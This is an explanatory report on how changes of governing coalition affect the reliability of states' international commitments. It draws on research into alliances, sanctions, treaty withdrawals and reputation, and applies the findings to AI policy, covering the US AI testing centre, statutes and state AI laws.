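A country's reliability also depends on how often its coalition changes. Suppose a dictatorship changes coalition once every 40 years and the new one abandons an alliance 40% of the time, while a democracy changes every eight years and the new coalition leaves 10% of the time. These invented figures give annual risks of

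0.40 / 40 = 1% for the dictatorship and 0.10 / 8 = 1.25% for the democracy.

The democracy would then be slightly less reliable over the long run, even though each of its changes of government is much less dangerous.

### UN votes, sanctions and trade

In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) repeated the test in four areas. They wanted areas that differed in how sharply they divide society, how much control the leader has, and whether international law binds the country, Mattes explained in an interview (*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, 2023). Trade, for example, has obvious winners and losers at home, while few voters follow the UN General Assembly, where the executive decides how to vote.

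| Area | What they measured | Were democracies steadier after a coalition change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alliances | Ending an alliance early | Yes |
| UN General Assembly | Changes in voting from one year to the next | Yes |
| Economic sanctions | Ending sanctions that a country had threatened or imposed | Yes |
| Trade | Changes in imports between pairs of countries | No |

Mattes says that a new coalition made little difference to sanctions unless the researchers left out the United States, which rarely changed its sanctions when its government changed.

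Studies of UN votes have found a similar pattern. Smith (2016), in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, found that a new leader was especially likely to shift a country's alignment with the United States if leaders there depended on a small group of supporters. *Country or leader?* found that after a change of leader, countries sided with the United States more often on the votes that mattered most to Washington, but their other votes hardly changed. Some apparent changes of policy may therefore be attempts to win American favour.

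A new coalition can also improve relations. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry*, which uses the CHISOLS data, finds that a long-running rivalry between two countries becomes much more likely to end when the leader's supporting coalition changes in one of them.

Trade was the exception in Leeds and Mattes's book, but a study of formal trade disputes found democracies steadier there too. Rosendorff and Smith (2015), in *Domestic Political Determinants of the Onset of WTO Disputes*, combined the coalition data with a list of complaints filed at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Their model has a country with three districts, each with its own industry. A democratic leader needs the support of two districts and an autocrat needs one. Both want to protect their supporters' industries with tariffs, but tariffs also raise the prices their supporters pay. The best tariff for a supporter's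 industry is

d / (4δ + 3σ) in the democracy and 2d / (5δ + 3σ) in the autocracy,

where d is demand for the product under free trade, and δ and σ measure how strongly demand and supply respond to its price. If d is 1.4 and δ and σ are both 1 (again invented values), the tariffs are 20% and 35% of the world price. If the country had promised the WTO to keep its tariffs below 25%, only the autocrat would break that promise. A change of government is also less drastic in the democracy, because any two majorities of the three districts have at least one district in common.

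Rosendorff and Smith's results fit the model. A new leader in an autocracy made the country more likely both to file complaints and to face them. In a democracy, a new leader did not raise the risk of a dispute and may have lowered it. This is compatible with the book's result, since a democracy could change its policy enough to affect imports without provoking a formal complaint. The study is only indirect evidence about broken promises, because a government that files a complaint may be trying to enforce a promise.

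### Withdrawals from military operations

José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero won Spain's election in March 2004 and brought 1,300 soldiers home from Iraq within two months. François Hollande won the French presidency in 2012 and withdrew combat troops from Afghanistan about two years ahead of schedule. Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2015), in *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001*, tested whether such exits are typical.

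The data cover 43 operations in which several countries fought together. Leaving out the country that led each operation and those that sent only token forces, there were 143 contributions by 62 countries. The contributing country changed its leader during the operation in 33 of the 143, and it withdrew early in 19 of the 143.

A change of leader raised the probability of an early exit by about ten percentage points on average. That is a large effect, since only 13% of all contributions ended early. The change multiplied the odds of leaving early by about 2.5 to 4.8, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for.

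However, Pilster and colleagues used a list of leaders instead of the CHISOLS data, so their result covers successions within a party, like Campbell's, as well as changes of coalition. They could not separate the effects of each, because only two democracies had changed coalition and then left early. Ireland left the UN force in Cyprus after the change of government in 1973, and Italy left Lebanon after a change in 1983. New leaders may also leave for reasons unrelated to their supporters. They did not stake their own reputations on the operation, and they may find it easier to admit that it is failing.

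In the models with the most controls, democracies were less likely to leave early. But in the fullest model, this difference almost disappeared if the country held a national election during the operation (−5.02 + 4.76 = −0.26 on the model's logarithmic scale). That model estimates 14 effects from only 19 exits, so its specific results could easily be due to chance. They are, however, consistent with an earlier study by Tago, which Pilster and colleagues cite. In the coalition that occupied Iraq, countries were more likely to leave in election months, although a new leader alone made no clear difference.

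### The debate on democratic reliability

The usual argument for trusting democracies is that voters and institutions hold leaders to their promises. Voters who value their country's reputation can remove a leader who damages it, which is much harder and riskier in a dictatorship. Foreign governments may encourage voters to do so by punishing the leader instead of the country. Legislatures, courts and civil servants can also obstruct a new leader who wants to change course. Mattes points out that Congress stopped Trump from lifting sanctions on Russia in his first term. Mattes also cites a South African court's ruling that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and South Africa is still a member.

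Leeds and Savun (2007), in *Terminating Alliances*, provide some of the statistical support for this view. They studied bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, using a competing-risks model to estimate the risk that an alliance would be broken separately from the risk that it would end in other ways. After controlling for events that changed an alliance's value, such as a shift in power, they found that democracies were less likely than other countries to break it.

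Other evidence is less favourable to democracies. According to Pilster and colleagues, a 2004 study by Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found that regular turnover of leaders made democracies less reliable allies, whereas Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that neither new leaders nor new coalitions had an effect in democracies.

Democracies may also have a good record because they promise less. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, examined alliances signed between 1815 and 2003. Alliances between democracies were more likely to require only consultation in a crisis, and defence pacts between democracies were more likely to apply only in certain circumstances. The United States limited its military obligations under a 1950s defence treaty for Southeast Asia to "communist aggression", so it did not have to defend Pakistan, another member, against India.

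Chiba and colleagues argue that democratic leaders choose their promises carefully because they face serious consequences for breaking them. If so, a firm promise from a democracy is good evidence that it expects to deliver, but we can learn little from its record on vague promises.

### Whether partisan division has weakened reliability

Leeds and Mattes also argue that democracies are steadier because successive leaders share many supporters. A democratic leader needs roughly half the voters, while the rulers of an oligarchy may need only 5% of the population. If leaders drew their supporters at random, about half of a new democratic leader's supporters would also have backed the predecessor, compared with 5% in the oligarchy. In Germany in 2021, for example, the Social Democrats went from being Angela Merkel's coalition partner to leading the next government under Olaf Scholz, so Mattes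 expected little change in foreign policy.

Political parties do not draw their supporters at random, though. If each half of a country always supported the same party, the two parties could alternate in power with almost no supporters in common. Mattes warns that polarisation could remove the centrist voters who pull both sides towards similar policies. She is especially worried about leaders who want to undo whatever the other side did. She also fears that governments that weaken courts and legislatures will become as changeable as autocracies.

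The CHISOLS data cannot yet show whether this has happened, because they stop in 2018, less than halfway through Trump's first term. In Rice University's *New Rice book*, Leeds suggests that Brexit and some of Trump's changes "may be exceptions". Mattes notes that the United States stayed in NATO under Trump, but she also lists his exits from the Paris Agreement, the Iran deal, the Open Skies arms control treaty and the World Health Organization. These exits would not count as broken promises in the four areas that she and Leeds measured. None of the agreements was a military alliance, and their sanctions test looked at governments ending sanctions, whereas Trump reimposed them on Iran. American foreign policy could therefore be steady by their measures and still very unreliable for the partners in those agreements.

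In September 2023 Mattes expected continuity on trade whoever won the next election, because both parties were competing for the same working-class voters. In April 2025 Trump imposed new tariffs on most of the world. One wrong forecast does not refute the theory, but the tariffs show that a president can change policy abruptly even when both parties want the same voters.

### An illustration of survival over twelve years

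Even a modest risk adds up over several elections. Suppose that a country has a 50% chance of changing its coalition every four years, and that a new coalition abandons a particular commitment 40% of the time. The risk in each four-year period is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the commitment survives twelve years with probability

0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

If the commitment needs two such countries, and their politics are independent, the probability is 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26. The 40% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

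| Chance that a new coalition leaves | One country still committed after 12 years | Both countries still committed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 86% | 74% |
| 40% | 51% | 26% |
| 80% | 22% | 5% |

The calculation also assumes that every new coalition is equally likely to leave. In practice some commitments have support from all the main parties, while others are certain to go when the opposition wins. Suppose that 40% of commitments end at the first change of coalition and the other 60% never end. A new coalition that inherits one of them for the first time still has a 40% chance of leaving, but the average survival rate over twelve years rises to

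0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.65.

In that case, partners can treat a commitment that has already survived one change of coalition as safe, and they have most reason to worry about a new one that only the governing party supports.

### Applying the alliance results to AI promises

Most promises between governments about AI are weaker than alliances. Alliances are usually treaties, and armies plan and train around them for decades. In the Philippines, according to Mattes, officials were so used to the American alliance that President Rodrigo Duterte's plan to move away from it had little effect. The AI safety institutes were just over a year old when Trump returned to office, so few officials had built careers on working with their foreign counterparts.

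The alliance studies also count formal endings. The United States has not formally withdrawn from Biden's AI pledges, so a similar study of AI would record them all as kept, including those that American officials now ignore. It would also miss reversals by a government that stays in power, such as the US government's sudden restriction of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

UN votes are closer to AI declarations in legal form, since a government can change its position on either without breaking a treaty. The domestic politics of AI policy may be more like those of trade. Testing and reporting rules impose costs on a few large companies with strong reasons to lobby a new government, and export controls restrict who can sell to whom. Trade is also the area where Leeds and Mattes found that a new coalition changes policy in democracies as well as non-democracies, so their results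 on alliances probably make democratic governments' AI promises look safer than they are.

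## How partners interpret a broken promise

When a government breaks a promise, its partner has to work out whether that government was unwilling or unable to keep it. The partner also has to decide whether to blame the leader, the leader's party or the whole country, because that affects how far it should trust the next government. Research on debt, treaties and international crises suggests that partners learn from past conduct but often reduce cooperation only a little.

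### Unwilling or unable

Putnam warned that a negotiator may pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. A leader who has lost interest in a deal can let the legislature reject it and then express regret. Putnam also gives examples of honest failures, such as that of Eisaku Sato, the Japanese prime minister, who could not keep a promise he had made to Richard Nixon during a dispute over textiles.

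Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise a belief when new evidence arrives, helps to show how suspicious a partner should be. In this invented example, the partner starts with a 30% suspicion that the leader is insincere. Ratification fails 80% of the time under an insincere leader, who may even want it to fail, and 30% of the time under a sincere one. If ratification fails, the probability that the leader was insincere is

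0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53.

A partner should be much more suspicious after a broken promise, but it would be wrong nearly half the time if it treated every such failure as a betrayal.

Suppose the partner also saw the leader campaign hard for the deal at home. Sincere leaders do this 80% of the time and insincere ones 20%. The probability of insincerity then falls to

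0.24 × 0.2 / (0.24 × 0.2 + 0.21 × 0.8) = 0.048 / 0.216 ≈ 0.22,

which is lower than it was before the vote. If the leader had made no effort, it would have risen to about 0.82.

Effort is good evidence of sincerity only if it is hard to fake. If insincere leaders campaigned 60% of the time, the same campaign would leave the probability at 0.46. A speech is easy to give, so it should reassure a partner less than a concession on another bill to win votes. Inaction can also mislead, because even a sincere leader has little reason to hold a vote he is sure to lose. Bill Clinton, for example, never sent the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate.

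Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's domestic choices can affect their reputation abroad, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. Their theory is about how leaders will behave in international crises, so it applies only loosely to ratification.

Even a partner who is convinced of a leader's sincerity should be careful. In the example, sincere leaders still fail 30% of the time. After a failed vote and a visible campaign, the chance that a similar promise will fail next time is

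0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.3 ≈ 0.41.

The true risk may be higher, because the defeat also suggests that the legislature is more hostile than the partner had assumed. Putnam therefore stresses a negotiator's record of winning domestic approval for agreements. He thought this was a major strength of Robert Strauss, the American negotiator in the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s. Strauss said he had spent as much time negotiating with American industry, unions and Congress as with foreign governments.

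### Punishing the leader and forgiving the successor

When a new leader reverses a predecessor's promise, that leader is plainly unwilling to keep it, so the partner mainly has to decide whom to blame. McGillivray and Smith (2000) argue in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* that partners do best to punish the leader who broke the promise and resume cooperation with the next one.

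The model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two countries. In each round, each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. After each round, citizens can replace their leader, but doing so lowers their payoff. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much the players value future payoffs. At 0.7, for example, a payoff in the next round is worth 70% of the same payoff now.

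If partners punish the whole country for ever, a cheat gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. Cooperation then requires a discount factor of at least

(4 − 3) / (4 − 2) = 0.5.

If partners punish only the leader, citizens can restore cooperation by replacing him. A leader who cheats therefore loses his job. Suppose he values holding office at 10 a round. He will keep the promise if his discount factor is at least

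(4 − 3) / (4 + 10 − 3) = 1/11 ≈ 0.09,

so even a very short-sighted leader would cooperate. This works only if citizens in both countries can replace their leaders cheaply. In the model, voters may want their leader to cheat and still remove him afterwards, because removing him ends the punishment.

McGillivray and Smith give the example of Jordan. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When Hussein died in February 1999, they quickly offered his son Abdullah money and trade, although Jordan's policies had hardly changed.

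The theory fits reversals by successors less well, because it assumes everyone in a country wants the same things from foreign policy. A successor often breaks a promise because his own supporters dislike it. After Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear deal, the Australian prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, pointed out that Trump had promised to do so "for a long time". Supporters who voted for the exit had little reason to remove him for it.

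Repeated alternation between parties is a more serious problem. McGillivray and Smith assume that a leader who loses office never returns, and describe this as a technical convenience. Trump did return, and a different leader from the same party might have made many of the same choices. With a discount factor of 0.9, the model's citizens would pay up to

0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

to restore cooperation permanently. If the old leader or an ally came back in every second round, they would get cooperation only half the time, and would pay no more than

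0.9 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.7.

Partners also gain less from forgiving the successor, especially if a joint project takes longer than one term to produce benefits. This is partly why Iran asked Joe Biden for a guarantee against another American withdrawal.

### Whether blame reaches the country

McGillivray and Smith leave open whether partners should hold the leader, the cabinet, the party or the bureaucracy responsible. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested part of this question in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018). They ran two experiments on reputations for resolve, meaning how likely a country is to stand firm in a confrontation.

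In the first experiment, 1,804 Americans read about a territorial dispute between countries A and B. The researchers randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether its current leader had been in power then, and how much control its leader had over foreign policy. Participants then estimated whether A would back down this time.

On average, they put the chance that A would stand firm at 80% if it had done so in earlier disputes and 35% if it had backed down, a difference of 45 percentage points. When A had changed its leader since those disputes, the difference was still 35 points, so a new leader inherited much of the old reputation.

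Participants also judged each leader by that leader's own record. When the leader had complete control over foreign policy, past conduct made a difference of 51 points under the same leader and 28 under a new one, a gap of 23 points. When leaders had very little influence, the gap was about 16 points. A second experiment, on a confrontation between the United States and Iran, found the same pattern with smaller gaps of 11 points for influential leaders and 5 for others.

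Renshon and colleagues conclude that reputations attach most to whoever has the most influence over the decision. If that also holds for promises, partners should treat a sanctions waiver or an executive order mainly as the president's promise, and look more at the country's record when a promise depends on the legislature. But the study was about standing firm in a crisis, which is different from keeping an agreement, and its participants were members of the public rather than diplomats.

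The experiments also cannot separate a party's reputation from its country's, because they compare the current leader with everything that outlasts him, including his party. On the Iran deal, party helped predict a president's position. Republican senators opposed the deal almost unanimously, so a partner could expect most Republican presidents, not just Trump, to be hostile to it.

Danielle Lupton gives more weight to individual leaders. In *Reputation for Resolve*, she argues that leaders build their own reputations over time, and that both their character and the situation affect their decisions, according to a roundtable on the book in RJISSF, a security studies forum. If she is right, a new leader would have more chance of escaping a predecessor's record than the first experiment suggests.

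### What investors learn from a default

In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz examines three centuries of lending to foreign governments. He argues that investors learn most about a government when it surprises them, so its reputation improves if it pays when they expected it to default and suffers if it defaults when they expected it to pay.

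The review *Debt Default and History* describes three types of borrower. "Stalwarts" always pay, "fair-weather" borrowers pay in good times but not always in bad ones, and "lemons" fail to pay in bad times and sometimes in good ones. A default during a slump shows that the borrower is not a stalwart, but it may be an honest government that ran out of money. A default during a boom is much stronger evidence that the borrower is a lemon. Partners can judge a failed ratification similarly, by asking whether a sincere government could have won the vote.

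Later evidence also supports reputation as an explanation. Eberhardt's *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default* compared explanations for defaults by developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2015. Reputation and spillovers from other countries mattered most, and the evidence for punishment and domestic politics was less convincing. Domestic politics may still matter more for other promises, since few governments win elections by pledging to default but some do by pledging to leave a treaty.

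Economists disagree about why a bad reputation hurts. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, point out that a country with good ways to save does not need its bankers for long, so the fear of losing future loans cannot by itself make it repay. They argue that reputation can matter more if the country also needs to be trusted in many other relationships. The harm from a broken promise therefore depends heavily on whether it affects cooperation on other subjects.

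### Cooperation after treaty withdrawals

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, tested this using data from the United Nations' treaty register on 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. Schmidt focused on 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave a treaty while the other members stayed.

For each exit, Schmidt compared the remaining members with similar countries outside the treaty. Schmidt measured cooperation by counting how many of the treaties the withdrawing country had already joined were ratified by each of these countries per year. The two groups had followed similar trends before the exits. Over the seven years from the exit, members ratified 7.9% fewer such treaties relative to non-members, whose behaviour did not noticeably change.

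The size of the effect is easier to see in absolute numbers. The average treaty had about 25 members, each ratifying about 2.1 treaties a year that the withdrawing country had already joined. Over seven years that makes

25 × 2.1 × 7 ≈ 368 ratifications,

and a fall of 7.9% removes about 29 of them. Partners who had relied on the promise became less cooperative, but they still ratified more than nine-tenths of the treaties they would otherwise have joined.

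The damage varied by the treaty's subject. After a country left an economic or security treaty, the remaining members also ratified fewer human rights and environmental treaties with it. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties reduced cooperation on those subjects but had a weaker and less certain effect on economic and security treaties. Schmidt attributes this to the direct harm that economic and security exits do to other members. The effect was also larger when a major power left or when the treaty had many members, so an average over all 222 exits probably understates the damage from a prominent American withdrawal.

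Members cut back cooperation by about the same amount whether or not the withdrawing country replaced its leader in the next six years. This is evidence against the idea that partners simply forgive a successor. But Schmidt counted any new leader, including one from the same party, and did not test separately for cases where an opponent of the withdrawal took over.

The results also leave out much of what matters for AI, because they exclude political commitments and governments that stop complying without formally leaving. The measure is indirect, since a country may ratify a treaty for reasons unrelated to any one member.

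Some evidence suggests that withdrawals do limited damage to the agreements themselves. Arias argues in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* that public support for international cooperation remains largely intact when the United States leaves, and that a wave of further withdrawals is unlikely. But people can support an agreement and still distrust the country that left it. *How American Treaty Behavior Threatens National Security*, published in International Security, argues that American conduct has caused confusion and anger abroad. It lists both withdrawals and failures to ratify treaties, which suggests that partners may resent promises the United States could not keep as well as those it chose to break.

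### How partners respond

Depending on the circumstances, a partner can wait for a better government, prepare a fallback, require the unreliable state to fulfill its side first, or proceed without it.

| Response | When it makes sense | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | Delay is cheap and the next government is likely to be friendlier | NATO members hoping to outlast Charles de Gaulle |
| Hedge | An alternative is affordable and would replace much of the benefit | Allies looking for other suppliers or partners |
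| Demand payment first | The two sides can exchange benefits in small steps | Qatar's 2026 proposal for a two-day exchange between Iran and the United States |
| Proceed without | The remaining members can achieve most of the goal | The Kyoto Protocol taking effect after the United States rejected it |

NATO members combined several of these interpretations in 1966. That March, de Gaulle announced that France would leave the alliance's agreement on the status of allied forces, and ordered American troops to leave. The allies had expected this for months but were still angry. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked de Gaulle whether the order included the Americans buried in military cemeteries. President Lyndon Johnson had told officials to avoid reprisals, and many allies thought they could wait until de Gaulle left office.

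While they waited, American officials urged West Germany to let French troops stay on its territory only if France gave allied forces rights such as transit and overflight. The United States used France's isolation to help conclude the Kennedy Round of trade talks. It also concluded the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union and others, and France did not join that treaty until 1992.

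According to Schmidt, NATO members ratified fewer treaties with France relative to other countries after the exit, but their ratifications had returned to earlier levels by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death. Waiting therefore worked fairly well in this case. Schmidt thinks France may be an exception, because de Gaulle was unusually influential and allies saw the exit as his personal policy. Renshon and colleagues' theory would also predict this.

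Partners can have good reason to hedge against a government even if they think it is honest. Suppose access to another country's AI test results is worth 100 to a partner. The partner could spend 20 on its own testing programme, which would provide benefits worth 60 if the access ended. The programme is worth building if the chance of losing access is above 20 / 60, or one in three. In the earlier example, a failed vote after a visible campaign left a 41% chance that the next promise would fail, so the partner should build the programme even though it thinks the leader is probably sincere.

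### Reactions to American AI reversals

The evidence on AI is thin and consists mostly of statements and summit signatures. Other governments went ahead without the United States on the Paris declaration, the A Coruña text on military AI and the 2026 international safety report. Such endorsements require little of a government, so they do not prove that these governments could achieve much without American help.

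Some partners also seem to be hedging. European lawmakers, for example, called for the EU to secure its own AI after the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models. Britain's plan to work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada is weaker evidence, because its minister attributed the plan to other countries' interest in the British institute's tests, and Britain still works with the American centre.

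China's new AI dialogue with Trump fits the idea that a change of leader can reset relations, but the talks were part of wider trade negotiations in which China had much more at stake.

No government has clearly refused a new AI agreement with the United States because of an earlier reversal. Dependence on American technology may be one reason. NATO members could move their headquarters from Paris to Brussels when France left the alliance's integrated military command, but a foreign testing institute that loses access to an American model cannot easily get the same model from another developer.

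## How commitments are built to outlast a government

Governments can make a promise harder to break by putting it into a statute, requiring long notice before anyone leaves, paying in advance, or sharing the work with bodies that a new leader does not control. These measures make a reversal slower or more expensive, but they don't stop a determined successor who has enough votes. Some of them also make governments less willing to promise anything.

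### Why treaties let their members leave

*Flexibility in International Agreements*, by the lawyer Laurence Helfer, compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. It argues that a government unsure how a treaty will turn out is more willing to join, and to accept demanding terms, if it can leave later. But easy exit also lets members leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others invest less in a treaty if they expect this. Very strict exit terms may deter governments from joining, and members who cannot leave may violate the treaty if the costs of compliance rise unexpectedly.

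A treaty that is harder to leave can end up with fewer members if fewer governments join. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 90% of governments join a treaty that is easy to leave, and 60% of those are still members ten years later. The treaty then includes 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of all governments. If a stricter exit clause meant that only 55% joined but 95% of those stayed, the treaty would include slightly fewer, 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 52%.

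It is less clear how much strict terms deter governments in practice. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal. A long notice period protects each member from the sudden exit of the others, and governments may value that protection more than their own freedom to leave quickly. Few of the agreements had such long notice periods, though, and having to give 24 months' notice instead of 12 is a small additional burden for a government. We can't infer from this result how governments would react to a treaty that was nearly impossible to leave.

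Governments leave treaties fairly regularly. Helfer counted 1,546 exits from multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 of the 5,416 treaties. Some of these exits were cooperative, because members were replacing an old agreement with a new one.

### Notice periods, waiting periods and escape clauses

Exit clauses most often require six or twelve months' notice. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) says the default is twelve months if a treaty allows withdrawal but does not mention notice. Some treaties also have a waiting period, the initial years in which no member can give notice. According to Helfer, *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found longer notice periods in treaties whose members are tempted to cheat one another, and longer waiting periods in treaties that governments use to bind themselves.

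The Paris Agreement has both, and they delayed the first American exit far longer than the second. Investment treaties, which protect foreign companies from unfair treatment by the host government, can be much stricter. Huikuri and Shim (2024) coded the exit terms of 2,536 of these treaties in *Never Let Me Go*. Some allow exit at any time, while others first bind both countries for five years to several decades. The strictest allow exit only during a set window and renew automatically if a government misses it. A government elected just after a ten-year renewal could therefore leave office before the next window opened.

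Huikuri and Shim find that democracies whose companies invest abroad agree to longer commitments with autocracies, whose promises to investors they trust less, than with other democracies. These commitments bind both sides, so a democracy that constrains its partner also constrains its own next government. It seems to accept this constraint mainly when it distrusts the partner.

Strict terms affect when a government leaves more than whether it leaves. Between 1995 and 2021, governments unilaterally ended 176 investment treaties, and India alone ended 75.

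An escape clause lets a government suspend an obligation for a time and remain a member, so a new leader under pressure at home could use one instead of withdrawing. The postwar trade agreement GATT let members restrict imports that were seriously harming their producers, and they used this clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. A member using it was supposed to compensate its partners or face retaliation, but over time both became rare. Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency. According to research that Helfer summarises, stable democracies with strong courts are the most likely to use these clauses, and autocracies are the most likely to abuse them.

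### Votes in the legislature

Iida identified the problem that negotiators do not know what their legislature will accept. A vote before signature addresses this and also puts legislators on record. Having that record probably helped South Korea's AI law survive the change of government, because Lee Jae-myung's party had voted for it before he became president. However, a negotiator with a fixed mandate has less room to bargain, and some deals will fail before anyone signs them.

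A country can still leave an agreement that its legislature approved, as the American exit from the 1992 climate convention shows. Requiring the legislature to vote before the country leaves protects a commitment more directly, but only while the legislature still supports staying. The South African ruling on the International Criminal Court relied on such a requirement. In January 2017 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed Parliament's authority to give notice of leaving the European Union, and Parliament granted it within two months.

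### A statute for the American testing centre

The American centre for testing AI models, originally the AI Safety Institute, has survived a change of president without a statute of its own. In February 2026 a Republican and a Democrat introduced a Senate bill to authorise it by statute, according to Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026).

House Republican Jay Obernolte argued that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also supported a statute but wanted the centre to focus on technical standards. Putting a programme into law also makes its limits harder to change, so a statute with that focus could constrain a later president who wanted more testing.

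In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have authorised $100 million a year over three years for the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, offers $20 million a year. Transformer reports that some lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped the House Science Committee from exceeding that amount. Obernolte told the committee that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

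According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the narrower bill authorises the $20 million for each of six years, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money every year. The section establishing the centre would expire five years after enactment.

An authorisation is permission to spend, so it gives an agency or a foreign partner little security, while money already paid gives much more. The Trump administration could cancel only the unpaid part of the American pledges to the Green Climate Fund. But a government that pays in advance loses its leverage over the recipient and uses up money its successor might have wanted for something else.

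A statute would protect the centre's existence better than its independence. In 2026 the White House left the centre in place but removed its director and told it to stop publishing assessments. To prevent that, Congress would have to specify who can dismiss the director and when the centre must publish its results. The AI Security and Innovation Act does order a study of whether the centre should leave its parent agency, NIST, and whether it needs more powers.

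International technical bodies are less exposed to a single election because several governments share control of their mandates. The UN's nuclear inspectors, for example, kept working in Iran after the United States left the nuclear deal. But they need the inspected country's permission to enter sites, and could not force Iran to admit them when it stopped cooperating in 2025.

By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January will have to start again, as Canada's AI bill would have had to after prorogation.

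### Costly steps and staged exchanges

Governments can also take early steps that a successor would find hard to reverse. In January 2016 Iran removed the core of its reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete. Under Reagan, the US Navy dismantled two submarines to stay within the SALT II limits, and no later president could return them to service.

Steps that are hard to undo leave a government exposed if its partner can undo its own side of the bargain more easily. The United States could simply stop renewing its sanctions waivers, while Iran needed months or years to rebuild equipment. This imbalance helps to explain the later idea of letting Iran store its newer centrifuges.

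Exchanging benefits in small stages limits this exposure. Suppose two countries promise each other ten reports on dangerous AI models, and each report costs 6 to produce and is worth 10 to the recipient. A country that delivers all ten first could lose 60 if the other country then elects a government that refuses to reciprocate. If they alternate, one report at a time, the country that goes first can lose at most 6.

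When partners exchange reports in stages, whoever is due to send the last report gains by withholding it. A partner who expects this may withhold the report before it, and the same reasoning can lead the partners to withhold every earlier report too. An open-ended exchange is safer because a partner who withholds a report always risks losing the next one. But it is slow, and a new government may take office before the partners have exchanged much.

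### State laws and federal pre-emption

A president can revoke an executive order but not a state law. In September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, California adopted a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York followed in December with a law that takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed one. These laws restored part of the federal reporting duty, which had already ended, in a form that a president cannot easily undo.

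The federal government can override state laws through *pre-emption*, in which a valid federal law displaces a conflicting state one. The Senate rejected a broad version for AI by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) recalls. The Trump administration has since tried other routes:

- In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
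- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws it considers too burdensome.
- In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a statement that some state AI laws are already pre-empted where they conflict with federal rules.

None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. EPIC, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the commission can override state laws. Pressure can still lead a state to change its law without a court victory. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act in May 2026, while lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending. The lawsuits may not be the only reason, since the act had critics in Colorado too. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many testing requirements.

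Supporters of pre-emption have a serious argument that differing state laws raise companies' costs. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, warned of "50 different state regulatory regimes" (AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026)). A company that sells the same model everywhere may have to satisfy all of them. But state laws also become more durable as their number grows. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said that pre-emption gets harder the longer Congress waits.

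The Great American AI Act draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The ban and the auditing duties would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

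In July the safety duties went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In November Trahan proposed changing it to "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. This matters for durability because if Congress replaces all the state laws with one federal law, a later administration can weaken the whole system by not enforcing it, and the states cannot fill the gap. With a floor, a partner could still rely on California's law if the federal government stopped enforcing its own.

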